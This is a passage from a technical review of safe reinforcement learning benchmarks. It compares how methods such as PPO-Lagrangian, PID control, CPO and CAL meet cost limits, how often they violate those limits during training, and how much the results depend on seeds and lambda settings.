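Ji and colleagues credit PID control with reducing the oscillations of PPO-Lagrangian. They report that the PID-controlled version spent less of its training in the cost range they label "Strongly Unsafe" and more in the safe range. Yet its final policies met the limit on 22 tasks, eight fewer than PPO-Lagrangian's.

These findings can both be true, since a method that aims for 25 can still end slightly above it even when its swings are damped. Five of PID's misses were this small, with costs between 25 and 30. But small errors cannot explain the whole gap. PID ended above 50 on six tasks and PPO-Lagrangian on only three, so PID's final policies were not consistently closer to the limit.

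The Circle tasks account for most of the difference. PID exceeded the limit on all ten, with costs from 33 to 62, while PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on four. On the remaining navigation tasks the two methods were much closer, at 16 of 29 for PID and 19 of 30 for PPO-Lagrangian.

Some of the Circle results look inconsistent. On PointCircle1, plain PPO earned a return of 55, and PPO-Lagrangian, CUP and FOCOPS earned 45 to 47. The other five constrained methods, including PID, earned 73 to 94. No constrained policy can earn a higher return than the best unconstrained policy, although PPO may not have found that policy. But the same methods fall into the same two groups on PointCircle2 and both CarCircle tasks, with a wide gap between the groups. Algorithm type doesn't explain the split, because PID and PPO-Lagrangian are both built on PPO.

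One possible explanation is that the two groups ran on different versions of the task or with different settings. Ji and colleagues do not comment on it. If this explanation is right, PID's failures on these four tasks are weak evidence about PID, and much of its deficit disappears.

The PID gains may also be part of the problem, because they have to match the size of the rewards. The team used the same gains for every task (0.1 for the proportional term and 0.01 each for the integral and derivative terms), although plain PPO's return was about 0.5 on AntPush1 and 94 on AntCircle1. On CarGoal1, PID had a return of 1.0 and a cost of 62, compared with 14.6 and 10 for PPO-Lagrangian, which suggests the controller wasn't working on that task. PID also had very low returns on CarGoal in the runs by Belouadah and colleagues.

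In the Safety-Gymnasium results, PID's smoother training did not lead to final policies that stayed within the limit more often. The results do not establish whether PID's final policies are safer.

### Compliance and return in one table

Counting compliant policies gives a method credit even for policies that do nothing. On DoggoGoal2, all eight constrained methods met the limit, and seven had a cost of exactly 0. The highest return among them was 0.28, compared with 42 for plain PPO. PPO-Lagrangian's lead comes partly from results like these. In 14 of its 25 compliant navigation results, its return was less than a tenth of PPO's.

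The next table covers the 20 level 1 navigation tasks and uses the normalised returns that Ji and colleagues published. The last column counts the tasks on which a method complied and also earned at least half of PPO's return. The middle column gives a median because some ratios are extreme enough to distort an average. For example, PPO's return on the Push tasks is so small that RCPO earned 530% of it on PointPush1.

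| Method | Within the limit (of 20) | Median share of PPO's return | Within the limit with at least half of PPO's return (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 | 26% | 3 |
| CUP | 11 | 25% | 3 |
| PID | 9 | 12% | 0 |
| PCPO | 9 | 25% | 1 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 | 66% | 5 |
| CPO | 8 | 57% | 3 |
| RCPO | 7 | 55% | 4 |
| FOCOPS | 7 | 30% | 2 |

PPO-Lagrangian complied nearly twice as often as TRPO-Lagrangian but had fewer results that were both compliant and useful. It had three, all on Circle tasks. Results were similar over all 40 navigation tasks, where PPO-Lagrangian had six such results, again all on Circle tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian had seven, and PID had none.

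Return alone is just as misleading, because policies with nearly equal returns can have very different costs. On RacecarGoal1, CPO had a return of 13.3 and TRPO-Lagrangian 13.4, both higher than plain PPO's. But CPO's policy had a cost of 65, more than twice the limit, while TRPO-Lagrangian's had a cost of 19.

The Button tasks were the hardest. On all ten, no compliant result reached a fifth of PPO's return. The best compliant result was TRPO-Lagrangian's on PointButton2, with 17% of PPO's return at a cost of 24.9. On RacecarButton1, all eight methods exceeded the limit, even though none earned more than 2% of PPO's return.

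Any single cut-off also makes small differences in cost count as large ones. On PointGoal1, CPO had a return of 20.5 at a cost of 27.4, and PCPO had a return of 18.8 at a cost of 20.5. CPO exceeded the limit of 25 by 2.4 unsafe steps in 1,000, but the ranking rule of Ray and colleagues places its policy below PCPO's and below a robot that never moves and incurs no cost. That rule is right if the limit marks a real danger threshold, but the benchmarks' limit of 25 is a convention.

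Half of PPO's return is an arbitrary threshold too, because nobody knows the best return that a compliant policy could earn on these tasks. On a velocity task, half may be close to the maximum because the speed limit rules out higher returns. On PointGoal1, a compliant policy can earn much more than half. In the CSPO experiments by Belouadah and colleagues, two methods earned returns above 21 at costs below 25, while plain PPO earned a return of 26 in the Safety-Gymnasium runs.

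### OmniSafe's published results

The OmniSafe preprint by Ji and colleagues covers the six velocity tasks and eight Goal and Button navigation tasks for the Point and Car robots, again with a cost limit of 25. The constrained methods do worse against this limit than they did on the larger set, because the eight navigation tasks are among the harder ones.

CPO exceeded the limit on all eight tasks, with costs from 29 to 49. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within it on three and TRPO-Lagrangian on two, although TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded it by less than 2 on three others. P3O, which uses a fixed penalty instead of a learned multiplier, exceeded the limit on every task, and its returns were only −2.1 to 1.6, compared with 18 to 33 for plain PPO. A penalty method can evidently do badly on both cost and return when its settings don't suit the task.

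In OmniSafe, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian each met the limit on five of the six velocity tasks. Both misses also appear in the Safety-Gymnasium paper, with almost the same costs. PPO-Lagrangian ended at 28.0 on Swimmer in OmniSafe and 27.7 in Safety-Gymnasium, and TRPO-Lagrangian ended at 59.6 and 59.9 on Humanoid. TRPO-Lagrangian also narrowly missed the limit on HalfCheetah in Safety-Gymnasium, at 25.2, but its cost in OmniSafe was 9.0. The close matches suggest that the two papers, which share most of their authors, also share code or even some runs, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

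The preprint also reports a standard deviation for each result, which is often larger than the average cost. PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 25.8 ± 35.0 on PointGoal1 and 55.5 ± 89.6 on CarButton1. Since a cost cannot be negative, such a wide spread means that many results were well below the average and a few were very high. Whether the method appears to meet the limit therefore depends on how many of the very high results happen to occur in the test. CPO exceeded the limit on PointGoal1 more consistently, with a cost of 28.8 ± 7.8, though its overshoot was smaller than PPO-Lagrangian's standard deviation.

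OmniSafe includes some methods that change the problem the agent faces instead of adjusting λ. Sauté adds the remaining cost budget to the agent's observations and penalises the agent once the budget is gone. On the velocity tasks, PPO with Sauté ended at costs between 3 and 19, within the limit, and on Ant it earned 91% of PPO-Lagrangian's return. Navigation was again harder, and on CarButton1 the same method ended over the limit at a cost of 52, with a negative return.

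Early termination ends an episode as soon as the accumulated cost passes the limit. Ji and colleagues note that this is why some of these methods have a cost of exactly 25.00. That value reflects the stopping rule rather than the policy's skill. A robot that reaches 25 unsafe steps within its first 100 steps gets the same score as one that reaches 25 at the end of a 1,000-step episode, though it is unsafe ten times as often.

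### HASARD: learning from images

In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) tested constrained methods on a benchmark that uses the engine of the video game Doom. The agent sees first-person images of 160 by 120 pixels instead of sensor readings. There are six tasks at three levels of difficulty. In Remedy Rush, the agent collects health items and incurs a cost for picking up poison. In Collateral Damage, it fires rockets at moving enemies and incurs a cost for hitting neutral characters. In Armament Burden, it carries weapons back to a starting zone and incurs a cost for exceeding its carrying capacity. The cost grows with the severity of the unsafe act, rather than simply counting unsafe steps.

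Tomilin and colleagues trained six methods for 500 million steps with five seeds, 50 times as long as the Point and Car runs on Safety Gym. They conclude that PID is arguably the most effective because it met the constraints consistently and most often outperformed the other methods. PPO-Lagrangian stayed close to the limits but fluctuated too much to satisfy them consistently, and it often had the lowest rewards. Sauté and P3O exceeded the limits in several environments.

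The final costs show that some of these margins are narrow. PID and PPO-Lagrangian have final costs around 50 on three tasks and around 5 on the other three, so the default limits are presumably 50 and 5. The results that Tomilin and colleagues highlight as the best within the limit are consistent with this. The table gives a few of the final costs, assuming these limits.

| Task and level | Likely limit | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PID | P3O | Sauté |
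|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden 1 | 50 | 109.3 | 52.4 | 49.8 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Volcanic Venture 3 | 50 | 347.8 | 52.5 | 49.0 | 49.8 | 246.8 |
| Remedy Rush 3 | 5 | 68.3 | 9.7 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Collateral Damage 2 | 5 | 61.1 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| Detonator's Dilemma 3 | 5 | 23.7 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 7.5 | 10.4 |

PID stayed within the limits of 50 and 5 on 9 of the 18 tasks, and PPO-Lagrangian did so on 3. When PID exceeded a limit, it was by no more than about 5%. PPO-Lagrangian usually overshot by 4% to 14%, and once by 95%.

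By a strict count that leaves out Precipice Plunge, P3O was within the limit on 10 of 15 tasks and PID on 7. However, P3O's violations were larger than PID's, at up to 50% over the limit on Detonator's Dilemma. Sauté had the largest violations, ending at about five times the limit on the hardest level of Volcanic Venture and more than eight times the limit on the easiest level of Precipice Plunge.

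Returns were better than on most of the Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks. On the first level of Armament Burden, PID earned 93% of PPO's reward at less than half PPO's cost. On Remedy Rush, it earned 75% of PPO's reward on the first level but only 25% on the third. On the first level of Collateral Damage, PPO-Lagrangian earned about two-thirds of PID's reward at a slightly higher cost.

PID beat PPO-Lagrangian here but lost to it on Safety-Gymnasium. The much longer training may have given PID's controller time to settle, and its gains may have suited these tasks better. Tomilin and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately, so the evidence doesn't support generalizing either ranking.

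*HASARD* also includes a baseline that subtracts the cost from the reward with a fixed weight, and its results were as uneven as those of fixed penalties in the earlier experiments. On the first level of Collateral Damage, this baseline ended at a cost of 24, nearly five times the likely limit. On the second level of Remedy Rush, it earned almost no reward. PPO-Lagrangian's cost followed the limit when it was raised or lowered on the first level of each task. Stricter limits reduced its reward, sometimes out of proportion to the change in the limit.

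Another experiment suggests that low returns under a limit partly reflect poor exploration. Tomilin and colleagues trained PID on the three levels of a task in turn, for 100 million steps each, and compared this with training for 300 million steps on the third level alone. On Remedy Rush, the staged training raised the reward from 6.65 to 18.82 and the cost from 3.89 to 4.90, still under the limit, which was probably 5. The directly trained agent had learned a much more cautious policy than the limit required. On Collateral Damage, staged training raised the reward by about a third with no increase in cost.

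Ray and colleagues recommended experiments in which an agent trained in one environment moves to another with stricter or different safety requirements, but they did not run any. Such transfer may be relevant to Doggo, which can learn to walk when it trains without a constraint.

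## Violations during training

Compliance is judged on the final policy, so a run can count as compliant after thousands of training episodes over the cost limit. In the CSPO experiments on PointGoal, PPO-Lagrangian finished with a cost of 22.0, under the limit of 25. But Belouadah and colleagues counted 112 epochs over the limit in the last 70% of training, or about 2,240 episodes at 20 episodes per epoch. This count excludes the first 30% of the run.

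Constraint violations during training in a simulator harm nobody, and only the finished policy's constraint cost matters because only that policy is used outside the simulator. Ray and colleagues expect this to change. Good simulators may be hard to build for very complex systems and for tasks that involve people, which would push researchers to train agents directly in the real world. Ji and colleagues repeat the forecast four years later. They also warn that their results may not transfer well to complex real-world applications. If a robot trained in simulation were then retrained on the real machine, violations during that retraining would matter too.

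### Unsafe steps before the first compliant policy

The multiplier λ usually starts near zero, so PPO-Lagrangian begins training almost like plain PPO. SafePO starts λ at 0.001 and updates it with Adam, which takes steps of roughly the size of the learning rate, here 0.035, however large the excess cost is. λ therefore grows by about 0.035 per update while the cost stays over the limit. It reaches 1, where reward and cost have equal weight, after about 29 updates, or 580 episodes at 20 episodes per update.

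This gives a rough estimate for PointGoal1, assuming that the policy first complies at about that point. Plain PPO ends at a cost of 48 there in Safety-Gymnasium, and the plot of the same task by Ray and colleagues covers costs up to about 80. The number of unsafe steps before the first compliant policy would then lie between

580 × 48 ≈ 28,000 and 580 × 80 ≈ 46,000.

The limit would allow 14,500 in that time. The true number could easily be half or double this, because the λ at which a policy first complies depends on the size of the rewards.

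Even so, the early phase accounts for a small part of the total. If the run then held its cost at exactly 25, the remaining 9,420 episodes would add 235,500 unsafe steps, and the cost rate over all 10 million steps would be 0.026 to 0.028, just above the target of 0.025. On CarButton1, where plain PPO ends at a cost of 399, the same delay could lead to 231,000 unsafe steps, almost as many as the limit allows in the whole run. That figure is probably too high, since a robot that has not yet learned to reach the buttons may run into fewer things than one with a fully trained PPO policy.

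A higher starting value for λ would shorten the delay but, as Ji and colleagues note, may keep the agent from completing the task.

### Cost rates on Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues divide each method's cost rate, which counts every unsafe step in training, by the cost rate of plain PPO on the same task. Averaged over the 18 tasks, the ratio is 0.245 for PPO-Lagrangian, 0.265 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.646 for CPO.

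These ratios don't show directly whether training met the limit, because a run with a steady cost of 25 also has a ratio above zero, and that ratio depends on how unsafe plain PPO is. Based on PPO's final costs from Safety-Gymnasium, the ratio for such a run would be about 0.52 on PointGoal1 and 0.06 on CarButton1. The last column of the table averages this estimate over the tasks for each robot.

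| Robot | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | Steady cost of 25 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.278 | 0.274 | 0.514 | 0.33 |
| Car | 0.238 | 0.244 | 0.545 | 0.22 |
| Doggo | 0.218 | 0.277 | 0.878 | 0.41 |
| All 18 tasks | 0.245 | 0.265 | 0.646 | 0.32 |

By this estimate, the Lagrangian methods took fewer unsafe steps in training than the limit allows on average, and CPO took about twice as many. The estimate is loose because it combines costs from two code bases with slightly different robots and uses the finished PPO policy in place of PPO's whole training run. The low Doggo ratios for the Lagrangian methods come partly from robots that earned almost no return.

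Of the two Lagrangian methods, TRPO-Lagrangian had the smaller violation at the end of training (0.018 against 0.026) but the higher cost rate during training. With three seeds per task, neither difference is large enough to rank them.

Ray and colleagues also plot the cost rate during training against the target of 0.025. The vertical axis reaches about 0.08 on PointGoal1 and 0.30 on CarButton1, so the least safe agents had cost rates roughly three and twelve times the target.

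These curves show the average since the start of training, so they lag behind changes in the policy. In the earlier example of a run with an episode cost of 100 for its first 1,000 episodes and 20 afterwards, the policy meets the limit from episode 1,001, but the curve would not cross the dashed line until episode 16,000, well beyond the end of the run. A curve can also still be below the line when the policy has recently become unsafe.

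### Time spent at the extremes

Ji and colleagues sorted the episodic costs from training on their 46 single-agent tasks into bands, from "Strongly Safe" to "Strongly Unsafe". Unlike a cost rate, these bands show how far the cost strayed from the limit. PPO-Lagrangian's costs fell in each extreme band more often than CPO's, which were more centred. They conclude that both methods oscillate around the limit, PPO-Lagrangian more conspicuously.

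However, the breakdown pools all tasks, so some of the spread could come from differences between tasks rather than swings within a run. PPO-Lagrangian's final cost was 0 on both DoggoGoal1 and RacecarPush1, where CPO's was 12.4 and 3.3. On AntCircle1, PPO-Lagrangian's final cost was 63.9, compared with 26.8 for CPO. A method whose cost stayed at these values throughout each run would also appear in both extreme bands.

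The final costs still give some support to the oscillation interpretation. CPO ended above twice the limit on six tasks and PPO-Lagrangian on only three. If PPO-Lagrangian spent more of its training than CPO in the most unsafe band, many of its worst policies must have come before the end of the run, so a table of final costs doesn't include them.

### Cost regret for ten methods

Milosevic and colleagues compare C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight tasks. They divide each method's cost regret by CPO's and report the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. This makes the comparison less sensitive to a few odd runs, but it also discards the quarter with the highest regret, which contains the runs that matter most for safety.

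TRPO-Lagrangian's final policies met the limit on average, but its regret during training was notably higher than that of the other methods that ended safe. Milosevic and colleagues attribute this to larger swings around the limit. FOCOPS and CUP, which also adjust a multiplier gradually, also combined good returns with high regret. C-TRPO's regret was about as low as that of the more cautious PCPO.

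P3O, the fixed-penalty method, had lower regret than C-TRPO because it kept its cost far below the limit, which also lowered its return. The result depends on the settings, though, since P3O did badly on both cost and return in OmniSafe's navigation results.

C-TRPO's recovery rule explains only part of its advantage over CPO, because C-TRPO without the rule still had lower regret than CPO with it. In most environments, C-TRPO's regret flattened over time, so most of its violations came early in training. When Milosevic and colleagues added noise to the predicted costs on the Ant velocity task, regret rose with the amount of noise.

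The figures for single tasks are uncertain. One regret value, for example, is 3,958, with an interval from about 1,494 to 6,729. Regret is summed over policy updates, so it understates the number of unsafe steps. At 20 episodes per update, as in SafePO, a regret of 3,958 would mean about 79,000 unsafe steps beyond what the limit allows.

### Whether agents must be unsafe to learn

Ray and colleagues argue that some violations during training are unavoidable for the methods they tested. They write that standard model-free methods without a replay buffer "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". A model-free method learns a policy without learning to predict how the world responds to its actions. A replay buffer stores past experience so that the agent can train on it again. PPO, TRPO and CPO have no replay buffer and discard each batch of episodes after one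 round of updates.

If a robot learns to avoid a hazard circle completely, its later batches contain no contact with the hazard. The cost critic trains only on these zero-cost batches, so it may come to predict zero even beside the circle. The shorter route through the hazard still earns more reward, and the new data contains no cost to discourage it, so the policy drifts back until the robot enters the circle again.

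In a Lagrangian method, λ also falls while the policy complies with the constraint. *SGPC* (2026), a proposal for steadier safe reinforcement learning, identifies this as a cause of repeated violations. The penalty on an unsafe action is λ times its cost advantage, and both factors can shrink while the robot behaves well. A replay buffer helps keep the cost advantage from shrinking because it retains data from earlier contacts with the hazard, but it does not stop λ from falling.

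The argument shows only that these methods need unsafe steps, not that they need to violate the constraint. With a limit of 25 and 30 episodes per batch, a compliant policy can supply 750 unsafe steps per batch, which is plenty to learn from. The need for unsafe steps sets a minimum cost rate, which becomes a serious obstacle as the limit approaches zero, but it doesn't explain why the cost exceeds 25. Those violations come from prediction errors in CPO and from the lag of λ in the Lagrangian methods.

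*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a small experiment on a single integrator, a simple system whose velocity the policy sets directly. CPO and the paper's proposed method, RL-SGF, kept the policy safe throughout training. A primal-dual method, which adjusts a multiplier as Lagrangian methods do, violated the constraint significantly whether its multiplier started at 0 or at 4. When training began from an unsafe policy, it also took much longer to reach a safe one. CPO has no replay buffer, so a method can learn without one and still stay within its limit, at least when the system is simple. CPO's record on Safety Gym shows that this doesn't carry over to robots in cluttered, changing layouts.

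### What a replay buffer changes

Ray and colleagues suggested that memory would reduce unsafe behaviour in training. Off-policy methods learn from stored experience, so experiments with them can test this. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a common off-policy method, and SAC-Lag adds a Lagrange multiplier to it. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that SAC-Lag severely underestimated its cost and kept to the limit poorly.

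The critic underestimates the cost of the chosen actions because the policy is trained to choose actions with a low predicted cost, and some predictions are low only by mistake. Suppose ten actions all have a true expected cost of 20, and the predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The lowest prediction will be about 12 on average, but the action the policy picks still has an expected cost of 20. The critic also uses its own predictions as training targets for earlier steps, so the error can build up. Stored data makes this worse, since much of it comes from older policies that behaved differently.

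Estimation errors of this kind affect cost control more than reward. Choosing between actions by reward only requires ranking their predicted rewards correctly, but the λ update compares the predicted cost with a fixed limit. If the limit is 25, the true cost is 26 and the estimate is 24, λ falls when it should rise.

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues propose conservative augmented Lagrangian (CAL), which trains several cost critics with different starting weights and estimates cost as their average prediction plus k times the standard deviation. If four critics predict 20, 22, 24 and 26, the average is 23 and the standard deviation is about 2.2. Under a cost limit of 25, the method treats the policy as unsafe with k = 2, where the estimate is about 27.5, but as safe with k = 0.5, where it is about 24.1. As the critics train on more data near the current policy, their predictions get closer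 together and the margin shrinks. CAL also adds a quadratic penalty on cost above the limit to damp oscillations during training.

Wu and colleagues tested CAL on Safety Gym and velocity tasks with 6 seeds against three off-policy methods:

- SAC-PIDLag sets the multiplier of SAC-Lag with PID control.
- WCSAC constrains the average cost of the worst outcomes instead of the overall average.
- CVPO uses expectation maximisation, an iterative technique from statistics, to find the constrained policy.

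The CAL paper reports costs from extra test episodes separately from the costs in each quarter of training. Test episodes can make a run look safer than it was while the agent was collecting data. CAL did better than the other three methods early in training, when the agent had seen little data. It reached about the same return and constraint satisfaction as the best on-policy methods, which learn only from fresh data, with far fewer steps and fewer violations during training.

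In ablation tests of CAL, stored data was not enough to keep violations low without the safety margin. Removing the margin (k = 0) significantly increased violations, and the method never reached a compliant policy on PointButton2 or CarButton1. Removing the quadratic penalty made the cost and return fluctuate severely. Too large a k or too strong a penalty limited the return.

CAL's early training on PointButton2 gives some support to the argument by Ray and colleagues. Its cost estimate did not exceed the true cost, although the method is designed to overestimate it. Wu and colleagues attribute this to costs being rare on that task and so harder to learn. A margin based on disagreement between critics offers little protection against events that none of them has seen often enough. An off-policy agent therefore still has to encounter unsafe events, but it can learn more from each one.

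*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) also finds continuing violations in off-policy methods. It reports that existing off-policy Lagrangian methods often have unstable multipliers and keep choosing actions with both high reward and high risk. Its own method, ALGD, learned from fewer steps than PPO-Lagrangian.

An agent that exceeds the cost limit can still do less total harm if it trains for fewer steps. Suppose an off-policy agent trains for 1 million steps at an average cost of 50 per 1,000-step episode, twice the limit, and an on-policy agent trains for 10 million steps at a steady cost of 25. The first takes 50,000 unsafe steps and the second takes 250,000, although the second never violates the limit. Cost rate is therefore a poor way to compare methods that need very different amounts of training. For a robot that learns in the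 real world, the total number of unsafe steps before the policy is good enough matters more.

Wu and colleagues also ran one test where violations had real consequences. Their policies placed bids for 47,244 advertisers on a live advertising platform over four weeks, to maximise what advertisers paid while meeting each one's target return on investment. Each policy could be updated only once a week, from the stored data, so every week's bids came from a policy that was still learning. The table gives total payments in normalised units and the violation rate for the return targets for the last two weeks.

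| Method | Week 3 payments | Week 3 violations | Week 4 payments | Week 4 violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | 208.65 | 18.15% | 226.37 | 17.26% |
| CUP | 59.47 | 20.88% | 95.80 | 19.50% |
| CVPO | 25.20 | 21.38% | 51.06 | 20.52% |
| WCSAC | 0 | 22.57% | 25.61 | 22.70% |
| SAC-PIDLag | 29.71 | 23.12% | 58.22 | 23.07% |

CAL had by far the highest payments and the lowest violation rate, but that rate was only about two to six percentage points below the others and was still above 17% in the fourth week.

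## How much results depend on seeds, settings and code

The benchmark papers report costs averaged over a few training runs. Each run has its own random seed, which sets the networks' starting weights and the random choices during training, so the same code can produce quite different policies on the same task. Ray and colleagues used three seeds per environment, and so did Ji and colleagues when they compared training libraries.

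### What three seeds can show

A 95% confidence interval for the average cost is

m ± t · s / √n

where m is the average final cost of n runs and s is their standard deviation. The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution and is larger when n is small, because s is then only a rough estimate. For three runs t is 4.30, so the interval extends 4.30 / √3, or about 2.5, standard deviations to each side.

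Suppose three runs end at costs of 15, 25 and 35. Their average is 25 and their standard deviation is 10, so the 95% confidence interval is about 25 ± 25. These results are consistent with a method that almost never takes an unsafe step and with one that averages a cost of 50, twice the limit.

| Seeds | Half-width if the standard deviation is 10 | Who used this many |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24.8 | Ray and colleagues |
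| 4 | 15.9 | Stooke and colleagues |
| 5 | 12.4 | Milosevic and colleagues, Belouadah and colleagues, Tomilin and colleagues |
| 6 | 10.5 | Wu and colleagues |
| 10 | 7.2 | Achiam and colleagues, for the ant and the humanoid |

With the same spread, it would take 18 seeds to reduce the half-width to 5. The formula also assumes that results are roughly normally distributed. Costs cannot fall below zero but can be very high in a few runs, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

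Someone who plans to train one policy and use it needs to know what share of runs violate the limit, and an average doesn't show this. If a method is run three times and every run complies, the share that violate the limit could still be as high as 63%, because at that rate three runs would all comply about 5% of the time. If ten runs all comply, that figure falls to about 26%.

Averages over many tasks are more reliable. Ray and colleagues ran each method 54 times, with three seeds on each of 18 tasks. CPO's violations were at least 16 times those of TRPO-Lagrangian for each of the three robots, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The same data are not enough to tell whether PPO-Lagrangian or TRPO-Lagrangian is safer.

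*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) includes an accidental test of how much training runs vary. The researchers train a Transformer on records of a teacher agent working on many tasks. The finished model adapts to a new task from its own experience, without changing its weights. Their method, A-Lag, adds an output that predicts the cost of each action and a multiplier λ that makes costly actions less likely. When λ is held at 0, the extra output doesn't affect behaviour, and training it doesn't alter the shared network, apart from possible side effects such as gradient clipping. A-Lag at λ = 0 is therefore almost the same model as the baseline, Safe AD, trained a second time.

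On the Ant velocity task, Safe AD exceeded its cost budget in 35.6% of test episodes, and A-Lag with its multiplier off (λ = 0) did so in 21.0%. Turning the multiplier on reduced the rate only a little, to 18.4%. Most of the gap between A-Lag and Safe AD therefore came from something other than the multiplier, probably chance. Each figure averages over many test episodes but only three trained models.

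Kwon and colleagues also report results for each seed. A-Lag had a lower average cost than Safe AD in all three seeds on two of the five tasks, and in two of three seeds on the other three. If the methods were equally safe, A-Lag would have the lower cost in all three seeds on a given task one time in eight.

### Cost and return as functions of λ

PPO-Lagrangian changes λ throughout training, which makes it hard to separate the effect of λ from the effect of its update rule. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by training with λ fixed. The first version, from October 2025, covered four navigation tasks. A March 2026 revision, under a new title, added four velocity tasks.

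For each task, the study trained PPO at 25 fixed values of λ from 0.1 to 10, each about 21% larger than the one before, with 10 seeds per value. Every run lasted 35 million steps, 3.5 times as long as the Point and Car runs on Safety Gym. The study averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training, about 1,750 episodes, which evens out some of the swings. Including the runs with automatic updates, it took 2,480 runs and about 57,000 core-hours.

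Spoor and colleagues also used Stooke and colleagues' gradient rescaling, which gives reward and cost equal weight at λ = 1 on every task.

They read λ* off each set of runs as the value at which the average cost crosses the limit. The table lists λ* at the usual limit of 25 and at a second limit, then the limits they recommend for future tests.

| Task | λ* at a limit of 25 | λ* at the second limit | Recommended limits |
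|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 0.80 | 1.07 (limit 10) | 20, 150 |
| PointGoal1 | 2.31 | 4.67 (limit 10) | 15, 40 |
| PointButton1 | 4.33 | 7.95 (limit 10) | 50, 150 |
| PointPush1 | 0.73 | 2.24 (limit 10) | 10, 50 |
| Hopper velocity | 1.11 | 0.07 (limit 400) | 5, 200, 400 |
| Walker2d velocity | 1.19 | 0.53 (limit 400) | 5, 400 |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 1.70 | 0.79 (limit 400) | 5, 400 |
| Ant velocity | 1.28 | 0.61 (limit 400) | 5, 400 |

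At a limit of 25, λ* on PointButton1 is about six times as high as on PointPush1, even though the rescaling has removed differences in the size of the rewards. Task difficulty doesn't predict λ* either, since λ* rises from Circle to Goal to Button and then drops for Push, which Spoor and colleagues consider the most complex of the four. Tightening the limit from 25 to 10 triples λ* on Push but raises it by only a third on Circle. Finding a good fixed penalty for one task therefore gives little information about the right penalty for another.

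Even λ* is a poor setting. When they trained with λ fixed at λ*, the cost often ended far below the limit of 25, at 4.75 on PointCircle1 and between 0.5 and 6.3 on the four velocity tasks. They attribute the errors to smoothing in the curves from which they read λ*. The scalarization fallacy may also contribute, because a small error in λ* produces a large error in cost if the real cost curve is nearly as steep as in the two-route example.

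### How the limit changes the ranking

Spoor and colleagues compared a fixed λ* with two automatic rules, the plain Lagrangian update and PI control (PID without the derivative term). Each cell of the table gives the return, then the average cost and its standard deviation over 10 seeds.

| Task and limit | Fixed λ* | Plain update | PI control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 25 | 1,292; 6.3 ± 6.3 | 1,683; 24.5 ± 6.2 | 1,444; 26.6 ± 15.7 |
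| Walker2d, 25 | 2,669; 3.0 ± 3.8 | 3,128; 22.6 ± 5.6 | 3,132; 29.8 ± 12.7 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 | 2,862; 4.8 ± 3.0 | 2,746; 22.3 ± 15.1 | 2,965; 16.8 ± 28.3 |
| Ant, 25 | −2,602; 0.5 ± 1.0 | 3,387; 27.8 ± 5.0 | 3,332; 18.6 ± 7.6 |
| Hopper, 400 | 1,980; 429 ± 199 | 1,683; 358 ± 35 | 1,713; 347 ± 45 |
| Walker2d, 400 | 4,334; 410 ± 319 | 3,400; 382 ± 59 | 4,089; 418 ± 25 |
| HalfCheetah, 400 | 4,089; 284 ± 428 | 2,940; 315 ± 191 | 3,366; 387 ± 62 |
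| Ant, 400 | 4,023; 506 ± 296 | 2,727; 323 ± 163 | 2,204; 377 ± 132 |

Among the methods that meet the limit on average, the one with the highest return often depends on the limit. When the limit rises from 25 to 400, the top method changes from the plain update to PI control on Hopper, from PI control to the fixed λ* on HalfCheetah, and from PI control to the plain update on Ant. On Walker2d, the plain update has the highest return at both limits. On PointGoal1, none of the three methods met the limit of 25 on average.

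The table supports automatic updates over a fixed λ because of the variation between seeds, not the averages. At a limit of 400, the cost varied far more between seeds under a fixed λ* than under either automatic rule. When one run turns out less safe than the others, an automatic rule raises λ in that run alone.

Ten seeds are sometimes too few to show whether a method meets the cost limit. With the plain update, the average cost is 24.5 on Hopper, under the limit of 25, and 27.8 on Ant, over it. But the 95% intervals are about 20 to 29 and 24 to 31, and both contain 25. Spoor and colleagues warn that individual runs can violate the limit even when a method's average complies. If the ten Hopper results follow a normal distribution, about 47% of runs would end over the limit, and on Walker2d about a third would. For 90% of Hopper runs to end under 25 with the same spread, the average cost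 would have to be about 17.

They ask whether users should therefore train with a stricter limit than they need. How much return this loses depends on where the limit lies on the curve of return against cost. On PointCircle1, return falls steeply once the allowed cost drops below about 20 and rises little above that. On PointButton1, the slope is fairly even. On Hopper, the curve is steep below 25, flatter from 25 to 300 and steep again above 300. The usual limit of 25 is therefore close to a bend on two of the eight tasks, where moving the limit slightly in one direction changes return much more than moving it in the other.

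This is why Spoor and colleagues recommend at least two limits per task, one where the curve is steep and one where it is flatter. They add that a steep curve means a restrictive limit, not necessarily a task that is hard to learn. The curves also depend on the algorithm. In a preliminary test on PointCircle1 with 5 seeds, PPO-Lagrangian reached a better trade-off between return and cost than its off-policy counterpart, SAC-Lag.

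The PI control result from Spoor and colleagues is weak evidence about PID in general. They set K_P and K_I to 0.0001, so the proportional term adds only 0.01 to λ when the cost is 100 over the limit. In the simplified model of the swing with k = 1, preventing swings at K_I = 0.0001 requires K_P = 0.02, which is 200 times their value. Their controller was therefore close to a plain integral rule with a small learning rate. Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one set of gains, and the first version of their paper concluded that PID control moves the tuning problem instead of solving it.

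### What each multiplier setting does

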